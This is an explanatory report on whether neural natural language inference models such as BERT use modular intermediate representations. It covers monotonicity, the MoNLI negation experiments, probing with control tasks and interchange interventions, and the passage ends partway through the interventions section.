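# Modular representation in neural natural language inference models

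## What would count as a module in a network that judges entailment?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either.

Neural networks learn to judge entailment from labelled examples and do it well, but how they do it is much less clear. A network might work through an inference in steps, say by finding how two words relate and then reversing that relation because the sentence contains "not". It might also arrive at the same labels with nothing inside it that corresponds to either step. Since 2020 researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by altering networks' internal states. Their experiments presuppose an account of what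 a separable step, or *module*, would look like inside a network.

### The task and its two standard training sets

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which had 570,152 sentence pairs and was about a hundred times larger than anything comparable. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

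Because both sentences must describe the scene in the photo, workers can assume they refer to the same event. Without that assumption, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" need not contradict each other, since they could describe different boats. The labels still record what readers ordinarily conclude, and readers differ. When four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs, all five labels agreed in 58% of cases.

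Captions are short and concrete, so tense, belief and words like "should" hardly matter in SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) criticized this in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* and built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) in response. It contains 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so researchers can test a network on genres it was not trained on. The strongest network they tried scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MNLI. Both corpora are still in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on them.

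SNLI and MNLI are not much help for isolating the steps of an inference. Williams and colleagues found that only 1.6% of SNLI's hypotheses and 1.2% of MNLI's differ from their premises by a single added, substituted or shuffled word. The other pairs usually differ in several ways at once, and the inference often depends on knowledge of the world. Studying the steps requires sentence pairs that differ in only one word.

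### Word relations and the contexts that reverse them

"Dance" is narrower than "move", because anything that dances also moves. The entailment relation between two words is called a *lexical relation*. It is forward entailment from "dance" to "move" and reverse entailment from "move" to "dance". In a simple affirmative sentence, swapping one word for the other gives two sentences with the same relation as the words. "The children are dancing" entails "The children are moving", but the same pair in the other order is neutral, because children who are moving may only be walking. Negation reverses the direction. "The children are not moving" entails "The children are not dancing", but children who are not dancing may or may not be moving.

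The general name for this is *monotonicity*. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, define it with functions on ordered sets. Here a ≤ b means that a is at least as specific as b, and f is a context with a slot for a word. The context is upward monotone if a ≤ b always implies f(a) ≤ f(b), and downward monotone (their word is "antitone") if it always implies f(b) ≤ f(a). The minus sign in arithmetic is downward monotone, since 3 is less than 4 but −4 is less than −3.

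"Not", "without" and the first slot of "every" are among the many downward contexts. For example, if every child who moves gets tired, then every child who dances gets tired. The second slot of "every" is upward, and some slots, such as the first slot of "most", are neither upward nor downward. Contexts can also be nested. If +1 stands for a context that preserves the order and −1 for one that reverses it, the combined effect of nested contexts is the product of their signs.

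Logics that derive entailment between sentences from word relations and the monotonicity of contexts are called *natural logics*. They work on the surface of the sentence, without translating it into formal symbols. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) presents a procedure that breaks the path from premise to hypothesis into single edits, finds the lexical relation that each edit produces, projects that relation through the surrounding context, and joins the results. For example, replacing "pants" with "clothes" in "Nobody can enter without pants" produces a forward relation between the words. "Without" reverses the relation and "nobody" reverses it again, so the original sentence entails the edited one.

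The NatLog program uses seven relations, including exclusion ("cat" and "dog") and independence ("hungry" and "hippo"), and each context has a rule for all seven. The rule for "not" swaps forward and reverse entailment and leaves equivalence and independence unchanged. NatLog reached 70% accuracy on a test suite of textbook-style inferences and got all but one of the quantifier problems right. It scored 59% on a suite of longer, more natural passages. Explicit steps therefore work well when an inference depends on word relations and context, but such inferences are a small part of what people infer from text.

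### INFER, and a lookup table with the same answers

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, study the smallest two-step case. Their algorithm, INFER, takes a premise and a hypothesis that differ in one word. It computes the lexical relation from the premise's word to the hypothesis's word, which is either forward or reverse. It then checks for "not" and reverses the relation if it finds one. If the final relation is forward, the label is entailment; if it is reverse, the label is neutral. Contradiction does not occur in this task. MacCartney and Manning also label reverse entailment as neutral in the three-label version of the task.

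On the plain pair "The children are dancing" and "The children are moving", the relation is forward, there is no "not", and the answer is entailment. On the negated pair "The children are not moving" and "The children are not dancing", the relation from "moving" to "dancing" is reverse, "not" turns it into forward, and the answer is again entailment. With the opposite orders there are four cases:

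| Premise word → hypothesis word | Lexical relation | "Not" present? | Relation after step two | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dancing → moving | forward | no | forward | entailment |
| moving → dancing | reverse | no | reverse | neutral |
| moving → dancing | reverse | yes | forward | entailment |
| dancing → moving | forward | yes | reverse | neutral |

If the word relation and the context are each coded as +1 or −1, the label is their product. Neither factor predicts the label by itself. A forward relation goes with entailment in one row and with neutral in another, and so does the presence of "not". Any system that gets all four rows right must somehow combine the two factors.

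INFER is a crude form of natural logic. It checks for "not" anywhere in the sentence, so it would misjudge the pair "The child who is not singing is dancing" and "The child who is not singing is moving", where "not" doesn't apply to the word that changes. It is correct for the pairs in MoNLI, the test set that Geiger and colleagues built, because whenever "not" occurs in those pairs, it applies to the changed word.

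A system with no steps could agree with INFER on every entry in a stored list of answers. Each entry gives a premise word, a hypothesis word, whether "not" is present, and a label, so a hundred ordered word pairs take two hundred entries. Geiger and colleagues describe a rival of this kind, a model that relearns each word relation in reverse, pair by pair, for use under negation.

The two systems differ on new combinations. Suppose both contain the information that a tulip is a flower, but only from sentences without negation. INFER can immediately derive "not holding tulips" from "not holding flowers", because it reverses whatever relation it finds. The list has no entry for that case and cannot create one.

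INFER and the list also differ internally. At one point in its run, INFER represents the pair "dancing" and "moving" only by the value *forward*, and it uses the same value for "tulip" and "flower". Changing that value to *reverse* changes the final label, whatever the words were. The list has no intermediate value that could be changed in this way.

Success on new combinations does not show that a network is modular inside. A test on unseen word pairs does rule out a bare list, but a network could pass it without computing INFER. It might have one rule for animal words under "not" and a separate one for food words. Such a network would handle a new breed of dog without ever computing a relation that holds across both groups. Geiger and colleagues say that no formal relationship connects solving a generalisation task with having modular representations, so they look inside the network.

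### Three things that people call a module

An internal state counts as a module if it carries one intermediate result of an inference and later computation uses it as that result. The value *forward* in INFER is a clear example. The definition requires this later use because a state can carry information that nothing downstream uses.

Researchers also call a group of weights (the numbers a network adjusts in training) a module when it specialises in one subtask, so that deleting it damages that subtask and little else. Designers can build modules into the architecture too. *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (2020) describes a neural network whose structure follows MacCartney and Manning's procedure. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) presents a similar design, in which one stage infers the relation between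 aligned phrases and the next projects it through the context. Under negation, for example, reverse entailment from "sports" to "table-tennis" becomes forward entailment.

Evidence for one kind of module, whether an intermediate result, a specialised group of weights or a built-in slot, is poor evidence for the others. A network may compute a lexical relation as an intermediate result using weights that also do many other jobs. A specialised group of weights may produce nothing that a logician would recognise as a step. The design guarantees that something passes through a built-in slot labelled "lexical relation", but it may not be the lexical relation unless training also checks the slot's contents.

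The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" in a different sense from all three in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor's modules are whole mental systems, such as early vision, and their defining trait is that they run without access to what the rest of the mind contains. For example, the two lines of a familiar optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. An intermediate result is a piece of information rather than a system, and a network may draw on everything it has to compute it. A specialised group of weights can take its input from anywhere, and a built-in part is isolated from the rest of the network only if its designer isolates it. Fodor also thought that general reasoning, which would include most judgements of entailment, has no modules. Geiger and colleagues instead cite his *The Language of Thought* (1975), and they take from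 that tradition the idea of combining old abilities in new ways to make more complex ones.

### Do systematic abilities need recombinable parts?

That idea is central to a long dispute about neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn described a regularity in human thought that they called *systematicity*, meaning that people who can think one thought can also think others with related contents. Anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" can also understand "Sandy loves the puppy". On the classical picture of the mind, this follows directly from the structure of thoughts. Thoughts are structured symbols, and these two have the same parts in a different arrangement, so anyone who has the parts and can arrange them can think both. Connectionist models, as people then called neural networks, consist of simple units that pass activity along weighted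 connections. This design does not require structured symbols, and one can easily train a network that handles the first sentence but fails on the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a network might serve as the hardware on which a classical system runs.

In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin describes a dilemma for connectionism. If it cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of cognitive architecture, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it offers no alternative to one.

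The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to go between the horns. In his scheme a structured thought is a single pattern of activity over many units, and the structure lies in how the pattern comes about. Each word has a vector (a list of numbers), each role in the sentence has one too, and a word fills a role through the tensor product of the two vectors, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. For "Sandy loves the puppy":

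s = Sandy ⊗ agent + loves ⊗ verb + puppy ⊗ patient

Swapping "Sandy" and "puppy" gives a different vector made from the same parts. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying s by the agent vector gives back exactly the vector for Sandy. Later processing can therefore depend on who loves whom. The parts are present in s in the sense that one can recover them, but they are not laid out separately like the letters of a word, since no unit or block of units in s belongs to Sandy alone.

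Fodor considered this last point fatal. He and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a classical symbol are present whenever the symbol is, so they can have effects, whereas a part that is merely recoverable has no causal powers of its own. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still maintained that Smolensky's solution does not work. The philosopher David Chalmers found a flaw in the structure of the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a classical system, so an argument that no network can have the right kind of structured representation must contain a mistake.

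Part of this dispute can be tested by experiment. Researchers can change a recoverable component of a vector in a trained network and observe the output to see whether the component affects later processing. Defining a module as an intermediate result that later computation *uses* requires only that effect, not classical symbols, so a vector of Smolensky's kind would qualify. Such experiments do not settle the other part of the dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why thought *has* to be systematic, and a network that becomes systematic after the right training shows only that it can be. Geiger and colleagues make the more modest claim that networks that do achieve systematicity do so through modular representations.

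*Compositionality*, often mentioned alongside systematicity, is a stricter notion. It is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Systematicity concerns which abilities occur together and leaves open how a system produces them. Geiger and colleagues hold that all compositional systems are systematic, but not the converse. INFER, for example, is systematic because it treats every word pair alike, with or without "not", yet it is not compositional because it never assigns a meaning to either sentence.

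To test systematicity, an experiment must define it in terms of what a network sees in training and what it sees afterwards. *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020) does this with quantifiers. A network trains on one quantifier with every kind of word replacement, and on every quantifier with one kind of replacement, and is then tested on the remaining combinations. For example, it might train on "Some small dogs ran, so some dogs ran" and "No animals ran, so no dogs ran", then have to judge "No dogs ran, so no small dogs ran". Answering such cases correctly is *systematic generalisation*. Yanaka and colleagues distinguish it from productivity, which is success on sentences with deeper nesting than any in training, and from localism, which is success on the simple parts after training on complex wholes.

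### Where a module could be in BERT

Geiger and colleagues looked for the lexical relation in BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. Researchers first train BERT on ordinary text to fill in hidden words and judge whether two passages belong together, then train it further on a task such as NLI. The input is a row of tokens (words or pieces of words): a classification token called CLS, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a second separator. Each token has a column of 12 vectors above it, one for each layer, forming a grid. BERT computes every vector in a layer from all the vectors in the layer below, so information from any word can reach any column. A small classifier predicts the label from the top vector of the CLS column.

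"The children are not moving" and "The children are not dancing" come to 13 tokens, counting BERT's three special tokens but not the full stops. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token at each layer, which makes 156 vectors. Nothing in the design reserves any of them for the relation between "moving" and "dancing". The relation might be in the vectors for one of the two words, or spread across the vectors for many tokens. It might also never form, if training has produced something closer to the list of word pairs.

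Geiger and colleagues restricted their search to the columns above the two differing words and above the CLS token, which leaves 36 vectors. To count as a module, one of these vectors would have to play the same role as the value *forward* in INFER. Being able to read the relation off the vector would not be enough, since the layers above might ignore it. Swapping the vector from "dancing" and "moving" with the one from "tulip" and "flower" would have to leave the label unchanged, and substituting the vector from a pair with the opposite relation would have to reverse the label, both in plain sentences and under "not".

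## Do NLI networks pass tests that seem to require modules?

There is little point in looking for the steps of INFER inside a network that gets the labels wrong. The November 2020 workshop version of Geiger, Richardson and Potts's study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, therefore begins with accuracy scores. Other groups ran similar tests at about the same time. Nearly all the networks date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to current language models. It is still debatable what a high score on such a test proves.

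### Sentence pairs that differ in one noun

To build MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI), Geiger and colleagues picked random sentences from SNLI's training data and chose a noun in each. They replaced it with a noun from WordNet, a database that lists broader and narrower terms for English words, but only if the new noun occurs in SNLI's training data and leaves a natural sentence. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". The original and edited sentences form two pairs, one in each order. The "plants" sentence entails the "flowers" sentence, and the opposite order is neutral. Without "not", the two labels would swap.

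MoNLI has 2,678 sentence pairs. The noun appears without negation in 1,476 of them and under "not" in the other 1,202. Half the labels are entailment and half are neutral, so chance accuracy is 50%. Since the sentences and nouns come from SNLI, a network trained on SNLI is unlikely to fail because of unfamiliar words or grammar.

Geiger and colleagues trained four networks on SNLI. CBOW ("continuous bag of words") combines the word vectors in each sentence and ignores word order. BiLSTM reads each sentence word by word in both directions. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) also matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis. The fourth is BERT. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, before and after further training on negated pairs.

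| Network | SNLI, before | Plain pairs, before | Negated pairs, before | SNLI, after | Negated pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Before the further training, BERT got 94.4% of the plain pairs right and 2.2% of the negated ones. The second score is close to the roughly 6% expected from a network that had BERT's knowledge of nouns but ignored "not". ESIM would have scored roughly 13% on the negated pairs if it had ignored "not", but it scored 39.4%, which is closer to guessing.

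The likely cause is the training data. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the scores, and Geiger and colleagues suspect that MNLI's examples do not show this kind of inference. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) similarly note in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* that benchmarks such as MNLI contain few downward contexts, and that networks trained on them tend to treat every context as upward.

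### Inoculation by fine-tuning

If missing examples are the cause, adding a small number of them should fix the problem. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) turned this idea into a general method for finding out why a network fails a new test. Researchers fine-tune the network, continuing its training on a small set of examples of the new kind, and then measure its accuracy on both the new test and the original one. If both scores are now high, the original training data had a gap. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the network. If the original score falls, the new examples conflict with the old ones, and the network may have learned a trick that works only on the new test.

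Liu and colleagues found that a model can score well on a set of sentence pairs about numbers without doing any arithmetic. In 35% of the set, the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are neutral. A few rules like labeling those pairs neutral are enough for a good score. ESIM needed only 100 examples to do as well on this set as on MNLI, but its MNLI score fell substantially.

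Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned their four networks only on negated pairs, and the training and test sets shared no nouns. The 1,002 training pairs involve nouns such as "person", "instrument" and "food". The 200 test pairs involve dogs and a few other animals, buildings, balls and cars. For each network, Geiger and colleagues tried different amounts of fine-tuning data and reported the version with the highest average of the SNLI and negated-pair scores.

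All four networks reached at least 90% on the negated test pairs. ESIM scored 96.2% and BERT 90.0%, but BERT kept nearly all of its SNLI accuracy, while ESIM lost 31 points, CBOW 13 and BiLSTM 7. The gap between BERT and ESIM on the negated pairs is weak evidence that ESIM handles negation better, since it comes to about a dozen pairs in a test set where 152 of the 200 are about dogs or buildings.

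Geiger and colleagues also left out parts of the training to see what the networks depend on. ESIM normally starts from GloVe word vectors, which are computed from large amounts of text. With GloVe but without SNLI, it scored 98.0% on the negated test pairs. With neither, it scored 35.5%. BERT scored 96.7% without SNLI, and 62.3% when it also lacked its pretraining on ordinary text. The test nouns never occur in the fine-tuning data, so a network needs prior information about how a word like "pug" relates to "dog", and training on ordinary text evidently supplies enough. BERT's 62.3% is still above chance, which Geiger and colleagues take as a sign that MoNLI contains some accidental clues to its labels.

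### Can a network pass without detecting "not"?

Geiger and colleagues designed the split so that a network could not pass by memorizing a list of noun pairs, and they believe it has to learn to reverse the lexical relation in general. They call this evidence weak. The design also gives a more specific reason for caution, which they do not discuss. The argument in the next few paragraphs is this report's inference from their set-up and scores.

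Every pair in the fine-tuning and test sets contains "not", so a network can get them all right by answering entailment if the hypothesis has the narrower noun and neutral if it has the broader one. This rule never checks for "not". It amounts to INFER with the second step replaced by a permanent reversal, so it would get every pair without "not" wrong.

CBOW's 95.5% suggests that the test requires little. When two sentences differ in one noun, subtracting one bag-of-words vector from the other cancels every shared word, including "not", and leaves only the difference between the two nouns' vectors. A classifier that can tell from this difference which noun is broader will pass.

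The runs without SNLI are stronger evidence. Those networks were trained without any labelled plain pairs, so they could not have learned from their NLI training that "not" changes the label. They still scored 98.0% and 96.7%, higher than the same networks scored with SNLI.

Networks do make this kind of mistake. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019), Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues tested networks on 5,382 pairs with many kinds of upward and downward context. When they added training data, the networks tended to improve on the direction that dominated the new data and get worse on the other.

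BERT's SNLI score is the best reply to the objection. Hardly any SNLI pairs have a negation in both sentences, so a network that reversed every word relation should do worse on SNLI, but BERT lost only 0.3 points. The same group's *HELP* (2019), which presents a training set of mostly downward inferences, uses the same reasoning. Its networks lost little MNLI accuracy after training on the new examples, and the paper takes this to suggest that they had learned how downward operators relate to the words they apply to.

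SNLI is an imprecise test of this, however. Workers wrote its hypotheses freely, as Yanaka and colleagues note in their 2019 paper, so a typical hypothesis does not just repeat its premise with one noun changed. If a network reversed the relation only when two sentences were otherwise identical, again without checking for "not", few SNLI examples would reveal this, and the loss could be as small as BERT's.

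BERT may also retain old skills for reasons unrelated to negation. In their 2020 study of quantifiers, Yanaka and colleagues trained networks on MNLI mixed with generated monotonicity examples. BERT's MNLI accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%, while a recurrent network's fell from 64.7% to 39.7%. They suggest that pretraining protects BERT against forgetting. Yet the same BERT scored 67.8% on monotonicity examples nested one level deeper than any in its training, and below 50% on those nested two or three levels deeper, so a network can keep a stable benchmark score while handling combined contexts poorly.

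ESIM's loss on SNLI is also hard to interpret. Reversing every relation would explain it, but ESIM may simply have stopped predicting contradiction, a label that MoNLI never uses but that is correct for about a third of SNLI. If ESIM had been equally accurate on all three labels and its only change was to stop predicting contradiction, its score would have dropped from 87.9% to about 59%, close to the 56.9% it got. Liu and colleagues mention differences in label distribution as a possible cause of such losses.

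Testing the fine-tuned BERT on pairs without negation would be a more direct check. Geiger and colleagues write that BERT fully achieves the correct behaviour on MoNLI, but their table has no score for these pairs after fine-tuning. A later network, BERT's successor DeBERTa, did distinguish pairs with one negation from pairs with none. She, Bowman and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it on MoNLI in *ScoNe*, and it got 96.2% of pairs without negation right and 100% of pairs with one negation over the noun, but only 8.9% of pairs in which two negations cancel out.

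### When is a generalisation task fair?

A test can also be too hard to be informative if the training data lack what a learner would need. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, propose a formal standard for fair training data. They describe a task as a tree in which each node applies a function to the results of the nodes below it. They define a simple learner that knows the shape of the tree and memorises what each function returns for each input it receives in training. The training data are fair if this learner ends up with a perfect solution, which it will if every function has received each of its possible inputs at least once.

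Their example uses eight logical sentences. Each has a truth value (T or F), the sign ⇒ for "if … then", and a second truth value with an operator in front of it. The operator is either ¬, which reverses the truth value, or ε, which leaves it alone. Four of the sentences are enough for training:

T ⇒ εF  
T ⇒ ¬F  
F ⇒ ¬T  
F ⇒ εT

These four apply ¬ and ε to both truth values, and ⇒ to all four combinations. The learner has not seen T ⇒ ¬T, but it correctly answers "false" because it has learned from F ⇒ ¬T that ¬ turns T into F, and from T ⇒ εF that T ⇒ F is false. An earlier test of De Morgan's laws for quantifiers does not meet the standard because it held back the only examples showing how certain pairs of quantifiers combine with certain relations. A network's failure on that test could therefore be due to the data.

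Geiger and colleagues call the MoNLI split "hard, but fair". The plain-pair scores indicate that the networks already have the word relations for the test nouns, and the fine-tuning data include both relations under "not", with other nouns. This use of "fair" is looser than the formal one, in which the simple learner receives the correct result at every node of the tree. MoNLI supplies only the final label. Intermediate results can matter a great deal. In the 2019 experiments, which used generated sentences with more than one quantifier, every network failed the hardest task when trained without them.

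Fairness guarantees that a systematic learner can pass a test, but it does not rule out other learners passing too, which is a weakness of the MoNLI split.

### New sentence structures and nonsense words

In a 2020 study, Yanaka and colleagues varied the context as well as the words. They generated sentences with four upward quantifiers, such as "some" and "at least three", and four downward ones, such as "no" and "few". They used seven kinds of replacement, including swapping a noun, dropping an adjective and adding "or walked" to a verb. On combinations of quantifier and replacement that did not occur in training, BERT scored around 75%, while two recurrent networks scored near chance (50%). When the training data included all the replacements for one upward and one downward quantifier, BERT reached 100% on the remaining quantifiers.

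BERT's success depended on sentence structure. The training sentences began with the quantifier, as in "Several small dogs ran". All three networks were significantly less accurate when test sentences began with "Slowly" or "Near the shore", although neither phrase affects the inference. Accuracy fell more as test sentences departed further from the training pattern. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to estimate the label from how the sentences begin.

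Deeper nesting also lowered accuracy. After training on sentences with at most one embedded clause, BERT got all new sentences of that kind right, but its accuracy fell to 75.2% with two embedded clauses, 55.0% with three and 49.9% with four. A recurrent network that follows the sentence's grammatical tree did better with two clauses, at 86.4%, but it too was near chance with four.

When trained only on complex sentences, BERT learned to judge sentences with two embedded clauses perfectly but got only 49.6% of the sentences with no embedded clause right. We might expect a network that worked through the long sentences step by step to judge the short ones correctly too. By the formal standard of 2019, though, this test is unfair because the training data don't label the smaller parts of the long sentences.

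Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, kept the sentence structure fixed and changed the vocabulary. Every sentence in their artificial language follows one template, as in "All brown dogs that bark don't run". Each block of vocabulary has six nouns and six verbs, ordered from narrow to broad, and all blocks share the same quantifiers, modifiers and negation. They trained four networks, of types common before BERT, to assign one of MacCartney and Manning's seven relations to each sentence pair. On new pairs made from familiar words, the networks averaged between 93% and 96%.

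Goodwin and colleagues then tested the networks on nonsense nouns and verbs that were not in the training data. People can tell that exactly one of "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" is true without knowing what a blicket is. The networks were much less reliable on pairs with this relation, even when both sentences used the same nonsense words. After training on 20 blocks, their accuracy ranged from 23.7% for the weakest network to 90.7% for the strongest. With 185 blocks, the range was 73.7% to 85.5%.

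Another test reversed the order of the two sentences in nonsense pairs that a network had labelled correctly. If exactly one sentence is true, the order doesn't affect the label, yet after training on 20 blocks, the networks got only 57% to 67% of these reversed pairs right. In a further test, Goodwin and colleagues changed one familiar word in a correctly labelled pair, for example "all" to "some". Every network did substantially worse on at least some of these changes than on ordinary test pairs.

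Accuracy also varied widely between blocks that differed only in their nonsense words. In the reversed-order test, the standard deviation across blocks was more than 30 points. A network that treated "all" and "not" the same way everywhere would do about equally well in every block. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that these networks let the meaning of such words vary with the nouns and verbs around them, which was not visible in the averages of about 95%. Their networks had no pretraining and the nonsense words had random vectors, so the result does not directly apply to BERT. However, Geiger and colleagues report only a single average for all the MoNLI test nouns, which does not show whether BERT's errors were spread evenly or fell mostly on one kind of noun, such as buildings.

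### The same labels from different steps

Even if BERT had passed all of these tests, we would not know what steps it used, because different algorithms can give the same labels. One alternative to INFER first checks for "not" and, if it is present, swaps the two words. It then finds the relation from the first word to the second and answers entailment if the relation is forward and neutral if it is reverse. For "The children are not moving" and "The children are not dancing", it swaps the words, finds that "dancing" is narrower than "moving", and answers entailment.

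This algorithm gives the same label as INFER for every possible pair, so no test set can distinguish them, however large it is or however researchers split it. But under "not", it never computes the relation from the premise's word to the hypothesis's word, the intermediate result that Geiger and colleagues are looking for. Jingyuan She and colleagues describe a similar case with two negations. One of their programs records separately whether each negation applies to the noun, another counts how many do, and both label every pair correctly.

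Low scores are also inconclusive. Before fine-tuning, BERT got nearly all the negated pairs wrong, but a network could compute the lexical relation correctly and still fail in this way if it lacked only the step that reverses that relation.

INFER and its alternative do give different outputs for any negated pair if someone sets the relation to forward just after the algorithm computes it. INFER still reverses the relation after that point, so it outputs neutral, while the alternative has already accounted for "not" and outputs entailment.

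## How can an intervention show that a network uses a module?

INFER stores the lexical relation in its own variable, so setting it to *forward* is easy. BERT has no labelled variables, and nobody knows in advance which numbers in its vectors encode the relation, if any do, or what values they take when the relation is forward. Researchers can train a second, smaller model to predict the relation from BERT's vectors, or they can replace one of the vectors and see whether BERT's output label changes. The first method takes much less computation, but it cannot show that BERT itself uses that information.

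### Reading a state with a probe

The smaller model is called a *probe*. To look for the lexical relation, researchers run BERT on many sentence pairs and save the vector at one location, such as above the hypothesis noun at layer 3. They train the probe to predict from that vector alone whether the relation is forward or reverse, while BERT's weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on pairs outside its training data, the vector must contain information that correlates with the relation.

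A probe is itself a learner, so a high score might reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. This could happen with MoNLI. In the pair "pug" and "dog", "dog" is the broader noun whichever comes first. A probe on the hypothesis noun's vector could do well by memorising that "dog" usually goes with *forward* and "pug" with *reverse*, even if BERT had never compared the two nouns.

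Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise by giving it a *control task*. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assign a random tag to each distinct word, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Information about grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that were not in its training data.

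*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that reads text with recurrent networks. These are some of their results for the first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
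| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units scores almost as well on nonsense tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of the same size scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. Some researchers had preferred large probes because a network might encode a property in a complicated way that a linear probe would miss. Others had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, to constrain large probes. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking the hidden layer or adding a suitable penalty on large weights reliably improved selectivity, but dropout did not.

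Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network stores information. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because probes can easily recognise individual words there.

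*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal model for the task only has to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a suspicious selectivity ranking. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a random task comes entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly one can encode the labels using the vectors, which avoids the careful tuning that selective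 probes need.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to language models that write out their reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from that reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so one control gives all states from the same position the same random label to measure how much a probe could gain from position alone.

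### Information that nothing uses

A perfectly selective probe would still leave a gap. Potts (2022), in *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, a talk about the MoNLI study and the work that followed it, illustrates the gap with a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It has three internal units:

L1 = z  
L2 = x + y  
L3 = x + y  
output = L1 + L3

With the inputs 1, 3 and 5, L1 is 5, L2 and L3 are both 4, and the output is 9. L2 has a weight of zero in the output, so it does not supply x + y to the final addition. A probe can still read x + y from L2 without error, so someone relying on the probe would naturally conclude that the final addition uses L2. A control task could not reveal this mistake, because the information really is in L2.

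The same problem can arise in BERT. The classifier predicts the label from only the CLS column's vector at layer 12, so a noun's vector at that layer cannot affect the label, even if a probe could accurately decode the relation from it. Nouns' vectors at lower layers can affect the label, but at layer 11 they have only one layer left in which to do so.

### Swapping states between two inputs

An *interchange intervention* directly tests whether later computation uses a state. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and save the state at one location. They then run it on a second input, the base, replace the state at the same location with the saved one, and let the network compute everything downstream as usual. Many researchers call this activation patching.

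In the adding network, suppose the base is 1, 3, 5 and the source is 4, 5, 6. Copying L3 from the source changes it from 4 to 9, and the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. A program that first computes x + y and then adds z would also give 14 if someone changed its intermediate sum from 4 to 9, so L3 plays the role of that sum. Copying L2 instead leaves the output at 9, so L2 does not play that role, even though it holds the same number as L3.

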